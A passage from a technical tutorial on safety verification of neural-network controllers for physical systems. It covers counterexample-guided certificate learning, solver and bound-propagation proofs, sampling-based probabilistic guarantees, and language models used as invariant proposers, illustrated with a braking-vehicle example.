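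The small positive constant m is there because h must be strictly negative at unsafe states. A loss of zero means the sampled states satisfy all three conditions.

An implication can be repaired by raising h(x′) or by lowering h(x) until x is outside the invariant, but the step term as written only pushes h(x′) up. A common alternative, max(0, (1 − γ)·h(x) − h(x′)) with γ between 0 and 1, also pushes h(x) down. It is the discrete-time counterpart of the condition with α from the previous section, and it limits the fraction of its value that h can lose in one step. The vehicle's certificate satisfies it with γ = 0.75, since the largest relative drop is from h(10, 3) = 4 to h(7, 3) = 1.

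Even in a small example, a candidate can have zero or near-zero loss and still violate the step condition. The candidate h = d − 2v violates it at exactly one state, (6, 3), where h(x′) = −1. If the sample leaves out this state, the loss is zero. If this state is one of 1,000 samples in the step term, the term averages 0.001, which is easy to dismiss as incomplete training.

Training alternates with a search for violations. Random sampling, or a numerical search for states where the loss is high, finds many of them with little computation. If it finds none, a sound solver checks the conditions on the whole region, and only the solver's acceptance counts as a proof. Any violation that either step finds goes into the training set, often with extra points around it, as in Wooding and colleagues' case study, and training resumes.

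### Fixed controller or joint training

The method so far assumes a fixed controller, so x′ depends only on x and the learner can change only h. If the controller is unsafe, no h can succeed. For example, the flawed network holds its speed at (7, 3), so the teacher can return (10, 3) → (7, 3), (7, 3) → (4, 3), (4, 3) → (1, 2) and (1, 2) → (−1, 1). An invariant would have to contain the initial state (10, 3) and therefore every later state, including the crash at (−1, 1). Bouajjani and colleagues' algorithm stops with an error when its examples contradict each other in this way, because the chain is a run that ends in an unsafe state.

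One can also train the controller and the certificate together, as Edwards and colleagues do in work that Abate describes. This produces a particular controller with its own certificate, not just a proof that some safe action exists at each state. The step term then changes the weights of both π and h, so training can fix the flaw at (7, 3) by making the network brake there.

But joint training complicates the exchange with the teacher. When the controller changes, a stored implication such as (7, 3) → (4, 3) may no longer be true, so the learner has to store the first state and recompute the second. The loss also needs a term for performance, because otherwise a vehicle that never moves would score perfectly.

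If a trained controller already works well, it seems better to keep it fixed at first, because any failure then has fewer possible causes. A chain of implications from an initial state to an unsafe one would be a good reason to switch to joint training. With either method, the teacher has to check the exact weights that will run on the machine.

### A simple program in place of the network

Zhu and colleagues (2019), whose work the first section introduced with the inverted pendulum, use the network as an *oracle*, a source of good actions for a simpler controller to imitate, so they don't have to prove anything about the network itself. The simpler controller is a short program that computes its action as a weighted sum of the state variables in each region of the state space.

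The search starts with all the weights at zero. Each step shifts them slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, simulates both versions, and moves the weights towards the version that stays closer to the network's actions, with a large penalty for unsafe states. A solver then looks for a polynomial h that defines an invariant for the program. Under the sign convention used here, h must never decrease from one step to the next. This condition is stricter than necessary, but it makes the problem convex, so efficient solution methods can be used.

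If the solver finds no invariant, it can't identify a state that caused the failure. Zhu and colleagues therefore use as their counterexample an initial state that no invariant covers yet. Their algorithm takes a region of initial states around it and repeatedly halves the region's radius until it finds a program and an invariant that covers the region. It then looks for another uncovered initial state. In one example, an oscillator with two state variables, the first invariant missed the initial state (2.249, 2), and a second program's invariant covered the remaining initial states. The final controller applies whichever program has an invariant that contains the current state.

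They tested the method on 15 simulated systems with 2 to 18 state variables, including a quadcopter and a platoon of eight cars, and ran each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. In seven of the systems, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. In the other eight, the network alone failed in 8 to 371 of the 1,000 runs, and the shield prevented all these failures. The shield added between 2% and 21% to the running time. Finding the programs and invariants took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes.

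The network remained useful because it controlled the systems better than the program did. In the cart-pole system, where a moving cart balances a pole, the shielded network took an average of 681 steps to settle, compared with 1,913 for the program alone. The network also helped find the program. For a pendulum with tightly limited control actions, ordinary reinforcement learning failed to produce a safe linear controller directly, but imitating the network produced one.

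The highest overhead came from a system with 18 variables, where the shield intervened 93,703 times. Zhu and colleagues judged 74% of these interventions effective, so about a quarter overrode the network unnecessarily. They acknowledge that the algorithm may never stop, since the regions can become arbitrarily small. Their proofs assume that the state changes at a constant rate during each time step of 0.01 seconds, which they note can be a poor approximation for strongly nonlinear systems.

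### Language models as learners

Since at least 2024, researchers have also used large language models as learners. If the teacher is sound, a wrong suggestion from a language model only wastes time, as it would from any other learner.

*LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to program loops. It prompts the model for short statements about the program's variables rather than a complete invariant, which the model often gets wrong. A search routine combines these statements into *lemmas*, partial claims that the tool proves one at a time. A new lemma may rely on the earlier ones, which makes each step easier.

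The vehicle's invariant splits up in this way:

1. At speed 3, d ≥ 6.
2. At speed 2, d ≥ 3.
3. At speed 1, d ≥ 1.
4. At speed 0, d ≥ 0.

The first lemma is inductive by itself, because the vehicle can reach speed 3 only from d ≥ 10, and d is then still at least 7. The second is not inductive by itself, since (5, 3) leads to (2, 2), but it becomes inductive once the first lemma is assumed, because that lemma excludes (5, 3). The third relies on the second, and the fourth on the third. Together, the lemmas are equivalent to d ≥ v(v + 1)/2.

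Each new lemma must hold at all positive examples, respect the implications and exclude at least one negative example. Once LimICE has proved a lemma, it discards the negative examples and implications that the lemma already handles, to keep the list from growing without limit. If the model only repeats itself, a second prompt asks it to explain why the lemmas so far are not enough and then suggest what is missing. If that also fails, ICE-DT takes over for 30 rounds.

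Fan and colleagues compared LimICE with eight earlier tools, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. All the tools that need a language model used DeepSeek V3.2.

| Tool | Solved, linear (of 367) | Average time | Solved, nonlinear (of 50) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimICE | 349 | 15.2 s | 47 | 8.8 s |
| Best earlier tool with a language model | 311 | 23.7 s | 38 | 23.5 s |
| Best tool without one | 263 | 3.5 s | 20 | 6.3 s |

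The times cover only solved problems, so they favour tools that solve just the easy ones. With a much smaller model of 7 billion parameters, LimICE still solved 326 of the linear problems but only 32 of the nonlinear ones. ICE-DT can only build linear tests, so it compensates for a weaker model on the linear problems but not on the nonlinear ones. None of the problems involves a neural controller. For a neural controller, the teacher would have to include the network in the step condition, which is usually the hardest part, and LimICE does not make that easier.

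*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write certificates for physical systems. The model receives the equations, the initial states and the unsafe states, and writes a certificate as an explicit formula. If the system has a control input, the model also writes a formula for the controller. The tool first tests the conditions at sampled states and returns any violation to the model. Candidates that pass go to solvers, which have 30 seconds to prove each condition or find a counterexample. If a solver does neither, a second agent tries to write a proof that the proof assistant Lean can check. The model may propose up to five candidates, within 40 minutes per system.

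Cao, Song and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on their benchmark of 105 safety and stability tasks. It verified 81 of them, 63 without any feedback and 18 only after feedback. They derived the figure of 63 from the full run rather than a separate experiment. FOSSIL 2.0, an established tool that trains neural certificates with counterexamples, supports 49 of the tasks. LLM2Cert verified 38 of these and FOSSIL 2.0 verified 8, of which only 5 passed under the benchmark's stricter conditions. The advantage is large, though the same team made both LLM2Cert and the benchmark. Other methods had produced certificates for two of the systems that LLM2Cert left unresolved.

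These results provide little evidence about the trained networks that this kind of safety work usually involves. When a problem requires a controller, LLM2Cert writes a new one as a formula, which is much easier to verify than a trained network. LLM2Cert might be most useful for finding a fallback controller with its own invariant, as Zhu and colleagues did by random search.

### How the search fails

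A learner can oscillate if it repairs one violation by reintroducing another. Suppose the vehicle's learner keeps only the latest counterexample. At k = 0 it receives (1, 3) → (−2, 2) and raises k to 3. At k = 3 it receives (10, 3) → (7, 3) and lowers k to 0, and the cycle repeats. A learner that is oscillating keeps getting new counterexamples at or near old ones. Keeping all the examples prevents this for a consistent learner. A neural learner can still oscillate, because training may reduce the average loss while leaving some old violations in place, so it helps to check the stored counterexamples separately after each round of training. If the network fits them and the teacher still finds violations elsewhere, more rounds may help. If the network can't fit them, more counterexamples won't help, and it probably needs to be larger or trained for longer.

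If the template is too weak, the learner runs out of candidates even though no chain of implications connects an initial state to an unsafe one. For d ≥ kv, we could prove in six rounds that no candidate would work. With a neural certificate, we usually can't prove that no choice of weights would work, so the only sign is that the loss on the stored examples stays above zero. Zhu and colleagues found no invariant of degree 2 for the pendulum or for a self-driving car within two hours, but found one of degree 4 in under 25 seconds for each. Larger templates can also take longer. For the platoon of eight cars, which has 16 state variables, degree 2 took about three minutes and degree 4 nine minutes, while degree 8 exceeded the two-hour limit.

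A search may also return an invariant that is correct but needlessly small. The learner that starts with all 40 statements about the vehicle ends with d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 + 1, which excludes (6, 3), a state from which the vehicle can stop in time. The teacher finds no counterexample because the invariant meets every condition. In operation, however, the shield overrides harmless actions. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on the pendulum, raising the degree of the invariant from 4 to 8 reduced interventions from 40,542 to 30,787. Engineers can check for this problem before deployment by simulating the fallback controller from states just outside the invariant. If nearly all of the simulations stay safe, the set can probably grow.

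Finally, the teacher may run out of time, which the tool must not record as either a proof or a refutation. Some solvers also give an inconclusive answer when they find a counterexample only to a slightly relaxed version of the condition. Passing this on as a real counterexample may rule out a correct invariant. For the 81 certificates that LLM2Cert verified, the solvers timed out on 13 conditions and gave this inconclusive answer on 8, and all 21 conditions later turned out to be true. More time may not help much. Solvers alone could prove 58 of the 81 certificates with 30 seconds per condition, and raising the limit to 15 minutes added just one. After a timeout, it is usually more productive to try a simpler candidate, divide the region into smaller pieces or use a different method of proof.

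## Proving the invariant for every state

For the braking vehicle, a teacher can evaluate the network in each of the 30 states where it matters. But a network that reads position and speed as real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, so the teacher needs an argument that covers them all.

The usual approach is to look for a violation and try to rule it out. For the step condition, a violation is a state x with

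h(x) ≥ 0 and h(f(x, π(x))) < 0.

In continuous time, the second inequality becomes dh/dt + α(h) < 0, which involves the gradient of h. Some methods scale poorly with the number of neurons in the network, and others with the number of state variables in the system.

### Exact methods

A solver for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) takes a logical formula describing a violation and either finds values that satisfy it or proves that none exist. The formula can combine the network, the dynamics and the invariant, and any counterexample is a concrete state. Many networks use the function relu(z) = max(0, z), and each such neuron creates two cases, z ≥ 0 and z < 0, so 64 neurons have 2⁶⁴ combinations. Solvers discard most of these without checking each one, but solving time still grows quickly with network size. Zhou and Tripakis gave the full step condition to Z3, a widely used SMT solver,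 for networks that steer an object through a two-dimensional maze. Z3 took 52 seconds for a network with two layers of 32 neurons and 20 minutes for layers of 56. With layers of 64, it exceeded the one-hour limit.

*Mixed-integer programming* (MIP) treats the search as an optimisation problem: find the state in the invariant with the lowest h(x′). If the minimum is at least 0, the step condition holds. Suppose the input z of a neuron y = relu(z) lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The neuron then gets a variable b that is either 0 or 1, and four linear constraints:

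y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·b, y ≤ z − l·(1 − b).

The constraints force y = z when b = 1 and y = 0 when b = 0. The solver keeps a lower bound on the minimum while it runs, so it can stop as soon as that bound reaches 0. But the constraints have to be linear, so one must first approximate any sine or product of state variables in the dynamics. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that both SMT and MIP scale poorly with network size.

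One can also enumerate the pieces on which a ReLU network is linear. Within each piece, every neuron's input stays on one side of zero. Sixty-four neurons have 2⁶⁴ conceivable on/off patterns, but a single layer of them divides a two-dimensional space into at most 2,081 pieces, a four-dimensional space into at most 679,121 and an eight-dimensional one into at most about five billion. Enumeration can therefore work well for systems with few state variables. It suits continuous time because the gradient of h is constant on each piece, and a condition on the boundary h = 0 needs checking only on the pieces that the boundary crosses. It doesn't work for smooth activation functions such as tanh, which have no linear pieces.

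### Bounding a whole region at once

*Bound propagation* gives up exactness for speed. It pushes an entire region of inputs through the network and computes limits that the output can't exceed. Take the tiny network

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), for x in [0, 2],

and the claim y ≥ 0. The first term lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1. Hence y is at least 0 − 1 = −1, which decides nothing. The true minimum is 0. The bound is too low because it combines the first term at x = 0 with the second at x = 2, as if x could have both values at once.

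Splitting the region at x = 1 solves the problem:

| Region | relu(x) | relu(x − 1) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| [0, 1] | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| [1, 2] | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

The lower bound is 0 on both halves, which proves the claim for all of [0, 2].

*Linear bound propagation* makes the split unnecessary by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. On [0, 2], relu(x) equals x, and relu(x − 1) is at most x/2, the line joining its values at the two ends. Therefore y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is at least 0 throughout the region.

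Using bounds that depend on the state x can matter more than splitting the region into smaller ones. For the vehicle in continuous time, full braking gives dh/dt = −v + v = 0. On a region where speeds run from 10 to 10 + w, plain intervals give a lower bound of −(10 + w) + 10 = −w. This is negative for any w > 0, so splitting the region can't prove dh/dt ≥ 0. Linear bounds keep both terms as functions of v, so the terms cancel exactly. Exact cancellation is rare for a complicated network, which is a good reason to train certificates that satisfy their conditions with some margin.

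Vertovec and colleagues apply linear bounds to control barrier functions that are neural networks. In continuous time they must bound products, since dh/dt multiplies the gradient of h by the rate of change of the state. They use a relaxation due to McCormick. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives

pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀,

a lower bound that is linear in p and q. The gradient of a network is itself a product with one factor per layer, so they apply the relaxation layer by layer, and then once more to the gradient and the dynamics. For the dynamics they use a tangent approximation plus a bound on its error. Control inputs add little work. The action enters linearly, so the best action lies at one end of its permitted range and the method only has to compare the two ends for each input.

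The procedure then divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. With α(h) = h, it treats each region of safe states as follows:

1. If the upper bound on h is negative, the region lies outside the invariant and needs no further check.
2. If the lower bound on dh/dt + h is at least 0, the condition holds throughout the region.
3. If some state has h ≥ 0 and the upper bound on dh/dt + h is negative there, the candidate fails.
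4. Otherwise, split the region along its longest edge and repeat.

Most of the splitting happens where h or the left-hand side of the condition is close to zero. Elsewhere, coarse regions are enough.

Vertovec and colleagues tested this on six systems with two to four state variables. They also gave the same trained networks to dReal, an SMT solver that accepts functions such as sine and tanh.

| Neurons per layer of h | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
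|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 10.6 min |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 30 min |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no result |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 36 min | no result |

Where dReal finished, bound propagation was more than 300 times faster, partly because it runs many regions in parallel on a graphics card. The largest network took about two and a half minutes, while a much smaller one took 36 minutes because its system needed three million regions. That system was most likely the cart-pole, the only one of the six with four state variables. For this method, an extra state variable seems to add more computing time than extra neurons do.

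### Grids and Lipschitz constants

A grid of test points covers the states in between only if one knows how quickly the tested quantity can change. A *Lipschitz constant* L limits this change to at most L per unit of distance. If the quantity is at least c at a grid point, it can't fall below 0 within a distance of c/L of that point.

For the tiny network above, y never changes faster than x, so L = 1. Suppose the claim is y ≥ −0.1. The smallest margin on the grid is 0.1, at x = 0. Each point therefore covers a distance of at least 0.1 on both sides, and 11 points at intervals of 0.2 prove the claim for [0, 2]. A cruder calculation that adds the slopes of the two terms gives L = 2, which is also valid but requires 21 points. The original claim, y ≥ 0, has no margin at x = 0, so no finite grid proves it this way.

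In n dimensions, a region with sides of length 1 needs about (L/c)ⁿ points. With L/c = 100, this gives

| State variables | Grid points | Time at a million evaluations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 0.01 s |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 1 s |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 1.7 min |
| 6 | 10¹² | 11.6 days |

Overestimating L by a factor of two multiplies the number of points by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. This matters in practice because multiplying the bounds for a deep network's individual layers often greatly overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant.

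A grid only requires evaluations, so it works with a simulator whose equations are unknown, provided that L is a true upper bound and not just the steepest change seen so far. Alavi and colleagues used a method of this kind as a baseline on a population model. With two state variables, it needed a million samples and 86 seconds. With three, it had not converged after 12 hours, and with 50, it ran out of memory.

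### When checking corners is enough

Alavi and colleagues avoid this growth by using monotonicity, meaning that larger states lead to larger next states. Their traffic result relies on the same property. They also require every state larger than an unsafe one to be unsafe, for example, when a state is unsafe because a stretch of road has too many cars. They prove that a safe system of this kind always has a monotone certificate. In the sign convention used here, this means that h never rises as the state grows.

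Two evaluations then settle the one-step condition for a whole box of states, even one with thousands of dimensions. Let x_low be the corner with the smallest values and x_high the corner with the largest. If h(x_low) < 0, then h is negative throughout the box, so the box lies outside the invariant. Otherwise it is enough to check that h(f(x_high)) ≥ 0, since every other state in the box has a successor no larger than f(x_high), and h at that successor is therefore at least as high.

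This made it possible to certify an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables in 787 seconds, using 13,666 simulator queries. But even a small system can require many boxes. With the ordinary one-step condition, a traffic model with two state variables needed 103,000.

This restriction is serious for many controllers. For instance, the braking vehicle isn't monotone if we measure its state by position towards the wall and speed. At speed 2, the network may accelerate to 3 when the distance to the wall is 10, but it brakes to 1 when the distance is 9. The second state is larger because the vehicle is further forward, yet its next speed is smaller. The controller is meant to brake harder as the vehicle nears the wall, and this behaviour violates the monotonicity assumption. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the embedding separates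 influences that depend on the same state, so its bounds may be loose for the same reason as the first bound on y.

### Training until the bounds prove the claim

The losses in the previous section covered only sampled states. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, replace the samples with bounds over whole sets. With the sign convention used here and a small positive ε, the terms are:

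- start: max(0, −lower bound of h over the initial states)
- safety: max(0, upper bound of h over the unsafe states + ε)
- step: max(0, ε − lower bound of dh/dt), added up over small regions that together cover the boundary h = 0

A total loss of zero proves the invariant, so the method needs no separate teacher. The boundary moves whenever the weights change, so the method has to cover it again after each update. A positive loss can come from either a real violation or loose bounds. Training reduces both, which pushes the network towards functions that are easy to bound.

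On each of 13 systems with two to nine state variables, set-based training succeeded from all ten random starting points, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds on a laptop. For a linear system with eight variables, it took one second on average and succeeded in every run, while FOSSIL, the counterexample-based tool from the previous section, took 48 seconds on average and succeeded in 80% of runs. FOSSIL was faster on a two-variable system with an exponential term, taking 0.1 seconds compared with 19 for set-based training.

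The experiments show that a flat boundary sometimes suffices in nine dimensions, but not that the method can handle curved ones there. For every system with four or more variables, Kranzlmüller and colleagues used a network with a single linear layer, which is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant and so has a flat boundary. In their tests on a linear system with four variables, a single layer always succeeded, in about a second, while a network with three linear layers and five neurons in each hidden layer succeeded in only 30% to 50% of runs, with average times from 99 to 440 seconds.

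### Dividing the proof

Neural network verifiers are good at bounding a network's outputs but usually can't express the dynamics. Zhou and Tripakis tried to encode x′ = x + 0.1a, which adds the network's input to its output, and found that existing verifiers did not support it. SMT solvers handle the dynamics easily, but not large networks.

Zhou and Tripakis therefore split the step condition in two with a *bridge predicate*, a statement about states and actions:

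1. If x is in the invariant and a = π(x), then the bridge holds for x and a.
2. If the bridge holds for x and a, then f(x, a) is in the invariant.

A network verifier handles the first part and an SMT solver the second. Together they imply the step condition.

The bridge must mention the state as well as the action. For the vehicle, the strongest true statement about the action alone is that it is −1, 0 or +1. That isn't enough, because it allows holding speed at (6, 3), which leads to (3, 3), outside the invariant. The bridge "a = −1 if d ≤ 9, and any action if d ≥ 10" works, and its two cases are the same as those in the original proof.

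Their algorithm finds such cases automatically. It starts with the entire invariant as one piece and uses bound propagation to bound the actions the network can choose there. The SMT solver then checks whether every state in the piece, combined with every action within those bounds, leads back into the invariant. If so, the piece is verified. If every combination leads outside, the candidate has failed. Otherwise, the algorithm halves the piece along each dimension and tries again on the smaller pieces. The algorithm may never finish, but it always did in the maze experiments.

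The divided proof took less than a second for the networks on which Z3 alone had taken between 52 seconds and 20 minutes. The largest network, with two layers of 1,024 neurons, took 1.9 seconds. A variant in which the object moves by a random fraction of the intended distance took 5.2 seconds and 102 splits. But both versions have only two state variables. Halving along each dimension produces 4 pieces in two dimensions, 64 in six and 1,024 in ten, so we can't infer much from these times about larger systems.

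*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method that splits the proof into two parts, only the second of which depends on the network. The user first defines an *envelope*, the set of actions permitted at each state, and proves in a logic for physical systems that any controller that stays within it is safe for unlimited time. A network verifier then only has to show that the trained network stays within the envelope.

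Consider the vehicle in continuous time, with a controller that picks an acceleration a and holds it for T seconds. If the vehicle is still moving at the next reading, a suitable envelope is

d − vT − aT²/2 ≥ (v + aT)²/(2b).

The left side is the distance to the wall at the next reading, and the right side is the distance the vehicle will then need to stop. At d = 20, v = 10, b = 5 and T = 0.5, the condition permits accelerations up to about 4.07. It excludes the acceleration of 5 that the continuous-time condition allowed and that made a crash unavoidable half a second later. The distance that would remain after an emergency stop never increases under any available acceleration, so checking the end of the interval also covers the time in between.

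The remaining proof concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, not motion over time. However, the envelope contains squared terms, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. VerSAILLE's companion tool, Mosaic, breaks polynomial conditions into linear queries and checks the regions left in doubt exactly. Teuber and colleagues used both to prove that collision-avoidance networks were safe for unlimited time in two scenarios, and to map the regions containing counterexamples in unsafe scenarios.

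Like the vehicle's 30-state proof, an envelope remains valid after retraining, and the engineer repeats only the network check. The algorithm builds a bridge from bounds on one particular network, so it has to build a new one after each retraining. But using a bridge requires much less skill, since nobody has to write an envelope by hand.

### Which results are comparable

The published times answer different questions.

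| Method | Trained network in the proof | State variables | Time per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound propagation | certificate | 2 to 4 | 1.7 s to 36 min |
| Set-based training | certificate | 2 to 9 | 0.5 to 19 s, including training |
| Monotone corner checks | certificate, sometimes also controller | 2 to 13,659 | 5 s to 3.9 h, including training |
| Bridge predicates | controller | 2 | 0.4 to 5.2 s |

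The most reliable comparisons are between methods tested on the same network, such as those of bound propagation with dReal and of bridge predicates with Z3 alone. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared set-based training with FOSSIL on the same systems, but the two tools trained separate networks and ran on different laptops.

The times for set-based training and those from Vertovec and colleagues are not directly comparable, even though three of the systems have the same equations. For the system with the exponential term, the unsafe set is a square in one study and a disc in a different place in the other. The tasks also differ, because set-based training searches for any certificate that separates the initial states from the unsafe ones, while Vertovec and colleagues verified finished networks that they had trained to make the invariant large.

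The number of state variables is also a poor guide to difficulty. FOSSIL solved a nine-variable system in 1.6 seconds in Kranzlmüller and colleagues' experiments, but it had not converged after 12 hours on a three-variable population model in Alavi and colleagues' experiments. An engineer learns more about whether a method will work on a particular machine from a small trial with its actual dynamics than from any of these tables.

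In most of these proofs, the certificate is a neural network, and the system often has no learned controller. The maze proofs cover a trained controller, but their invariant is a rectangle. When the controller and the certificate are both large networks, the proof has to bound one network inside another, and none of these benchmarks shows how well that works for an ordinary, non-monotone system.

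### Proved, refuted, undecided

If a teacher returns "proved", the condition holds at every state of the model for the exact weights it checked, barring rounding errors and bugs in the verifier. Only this answer justifies treating the set as an invariant.

A "refuted" result should come with a state, or a region of states, where the condition fails. Evaluating the condition directly at such a state takes almost no time and catches false alarms. Direct evaluation can also refute claims that bounds never will. For the tiny network, the claim y > 0 fails only at x = 0. Any region of positive width that contains this point gets a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound above 0, so splitting goes on forever, while evaluating y at x = 0 refutes the claim at once.

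A refutation rules out the candidate invariant, but not necessarily the controller. In one maze experiment, the algorithm took 2.2 seconds to show that a network with two layers of 128 neurons breaks the step condition. Zhou and Tripakis had used the same rectangle as the candidate for every network, and a different set might have worked for this one.

An "undecided" result leaves open whether the condition is true. Proving the condition on 99.9% of the regions doesn't make the system 99.9% safe, because the closed loop may drive the state into the remaining regions. The engineer can use the remedies for a timeout in the previous section or retrain for a larger margin.

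We can also remove the undecided states from the invariant, but then we must recheck the states that lead to them. Suppose the teacher can't establish what the vehicle's network does at (3, 2). If we remove that state, we must also remove (6, 3), because braking there leads to (3, 2). No remaining state leads to either of them, so the removal stops and the smaller set is an inductive invariant. If the removal had reached an initial state, the start condition would have failed and there would be no proof.

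## Certifying an invariant from sampled trajectories

The proofs so far required either the system's equations or a reliable limit on how fast its behaviour changes between sample points. For many machines, engineers have neither. They can only run the closed loop and record its *trajectory*, the list of states it passes through. In their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) identify the central difficulty as the need for a guarantee that covers unobserved runs, when a finite set of recordings can't capture every behaviour.

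### Fresh trials

The simplest method is to freeze the controller and the invariant, then run new trials. Each trial draws an initial state at random, runs the closed loop for T steps and counts as a failure if the state ever leaves the invariant. If each trial has an unknown probability p of failing, N independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 1,000, this is about 1% when p = 0.46% and smaller when p is larger. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the engineer can therefore claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 0.46%.

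This claim contains two probabilities. The *violation level* ε, here 0.46%, is an upper bound on the share of future runs that fail. The *confidence*, here 99%, accounts for the chance that the 1,000 trials were lucky. If many teams used this procedure, at most 1% of them would claim a bound that is too low. Claims of this form are called *probably approximately correct* (PAC), where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the violation level.

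If r of the N trials fail, the bound at confidence 1 − β is the value of ε that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to r) C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most r failures when the true rate is ε. With 1,000 trials and 99% confidence, one failure raises the bound to 0.66% and five failures raise it to 1.3%.

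| Violation level | Failure-free trials for 99% confidence | For 99.999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 1,146 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 11,508 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 115,124 |

Raising confidence requires relatively few extra trials. Making a misleading sample a thousand times less likely takes only 2.5 times as many trials, while certifying a violation level ten times lower takes ten times as many.

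The formula applies only if the trials are new. It no longer applies if an engineer repairs a failure and then repeats the same trials, or if the controller was trained on those trajectories, a case the next section covers. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting trade-off when data are limited. Reserving more runs for testing tightens the bound but leaves fewer for training, which makes the design worse.

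Trials can also produce a margin instead of a pass or a failure. Suppose an engineer records the lowest value of h in each of 1,000 trials. With 99% confidence, the probability that h falls below the lowest of these values in a new run is at most 0.46%, and the probability that it falls below the sixth lowest is at most 1.3%. This technique is called *conformal prediction*, and the engineer must choose which rank to use before looking at the results.

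### Limits of a bound on runs

A low violation level can still mean many accidents. Suppose the vehicle has the flaw at (7, 3) and one drive in 1,000 reaches that state. A thousand test drives would have a 37% chance of missing the flaw. The claim of 0.46% would be correct, but a fleet making 10,000 drives a day would have about ten crashes a day.

The bound holds only for runs from the same distribution as the trials. If the distribution changes in operation, but no kind of run becomes more than five times as likely as it was in the trials, the violation level is at most five times as high, or 2.3%. If the vehicle never drove on a wet road in the trials, the bound doesn't cover wet roads. Trials on a single machine on a single day may also not be independent, because they may share a hidden cause such as tyre temperature.

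Trials of 100 steps provide evidence only about the first 100 steps. A longer run is not equivalent to several 100-step trials, because the state after 100 steps usually has a different distribution from the initial state.

Even an unlimited number of clean trials would not prove that a set is an inductive invariant. For the vehicle without the flaw, the candidate d ≥ 0 would pass them all, because no run visits states such as (1, 3). But if an unexpected push puts the vehicle in that state, software that checks only d ≥ 0 will not raise an alarm before the crash.

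### Why a small compression set helps

The same runs can sometimes be used both to train a certificate and to bound its violation level. Suppose a learner computes the smallest distance to the wall in N runs and uses it as the minimum distance for all runs. The closest run alone would give the same minimum. A new run violates this minimum only if it comes closer to the wall than all the others. Since all N + 1 runs come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the closest (ignoring ties), so the new run violates the minimum with probability 1/(N + 1).

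A *compression set* is a subset of the training runs from which the algorithm would return the same result as from all of them. If it contains k runs, the same symmetry suggests that a new run changes the set with probability about k/N. *Learning by Compression* (2026) shows that this ratio, plus a margin, estimates the probability for a broad class of algorithms. If the compression set is small, most of the runs were not needed for training but satisfied the certificate anyway, so they provide evidence about new runs much as fresh trials do.

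Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, use this idea to train a neural certificate on N trajectories from an unknown system. Their proof has three steps:

1. If a new trajectory violates the certificate, adding it to the training data would have changed the certificate.
2. If the certificate changes, the compression set must have changed as well.
3. By a theorem from Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, the compression set changes with probability at most ε(k, β, N), with confidence 1 − β.

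The converse of the first two steps can fail, since a new trajectory may alter the set without violating the certificate. The bound may therefore be higher than necessary. The function ε(k, β, N) is the solution of a long polynomial equation, but for the experiments below it is almost exactly the larger solution of

C(N, k)·εᵏ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = β/(2Nε).

With 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 1.8% for one trajectory in the compression set, 2.7% for five and 15.8% for 100. Neither the number of state variables nor the size of the network appears in the equation. The bound can be computed only after training, because k, the number of trajectories in the compression set, is unknown until then.

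The theorem has several assumptions. The trajectories must be independent and come from one distribution, and no single trajectory may have a positive probability. The vehicle with integer states breaks the second of these requirements, since the same drive can occur twice. The algorithm must also satisfy two conditions:

- *Preference:* if a subset is not a compression set for some data, it does not become one when another trajectory is added.
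- *Non-associativity:* if a subset remains a compression set when any one of several new trajectories is added, it also remains one when all of them are added together.

### Training with a compression set

The certificate h that Rickard and colleagues train covers T steps. The conditions on initial and unsafe states are the usual ones, but in each step h may fall by less than

(lowest h at initial states − highest h at unsafe states)/T.

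If h is at least 2 at every initial state, at most −1 at every unsafe state, and falls by less than 0.03 per step, then it stays above −1 for T = 100 steps, so the run is safe for that long. But h can drop below 0 during the run, so the set h ≥ 0 need not be an invariant.

The conditions on initial and unsafe states don't involve the dynamics, so the algorithm checks them on a dense grid of points that don't count towards N. The grid leaves the states between its points unchecked, but the bound propagation described in the previous section could cover them, because these conditions involve only the known network h.

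Training starts from fixed weights that do not depend on the data, and goes as follows:

1. Adjust the weights until the conditions on initial and unsafe states hold at the grid points.
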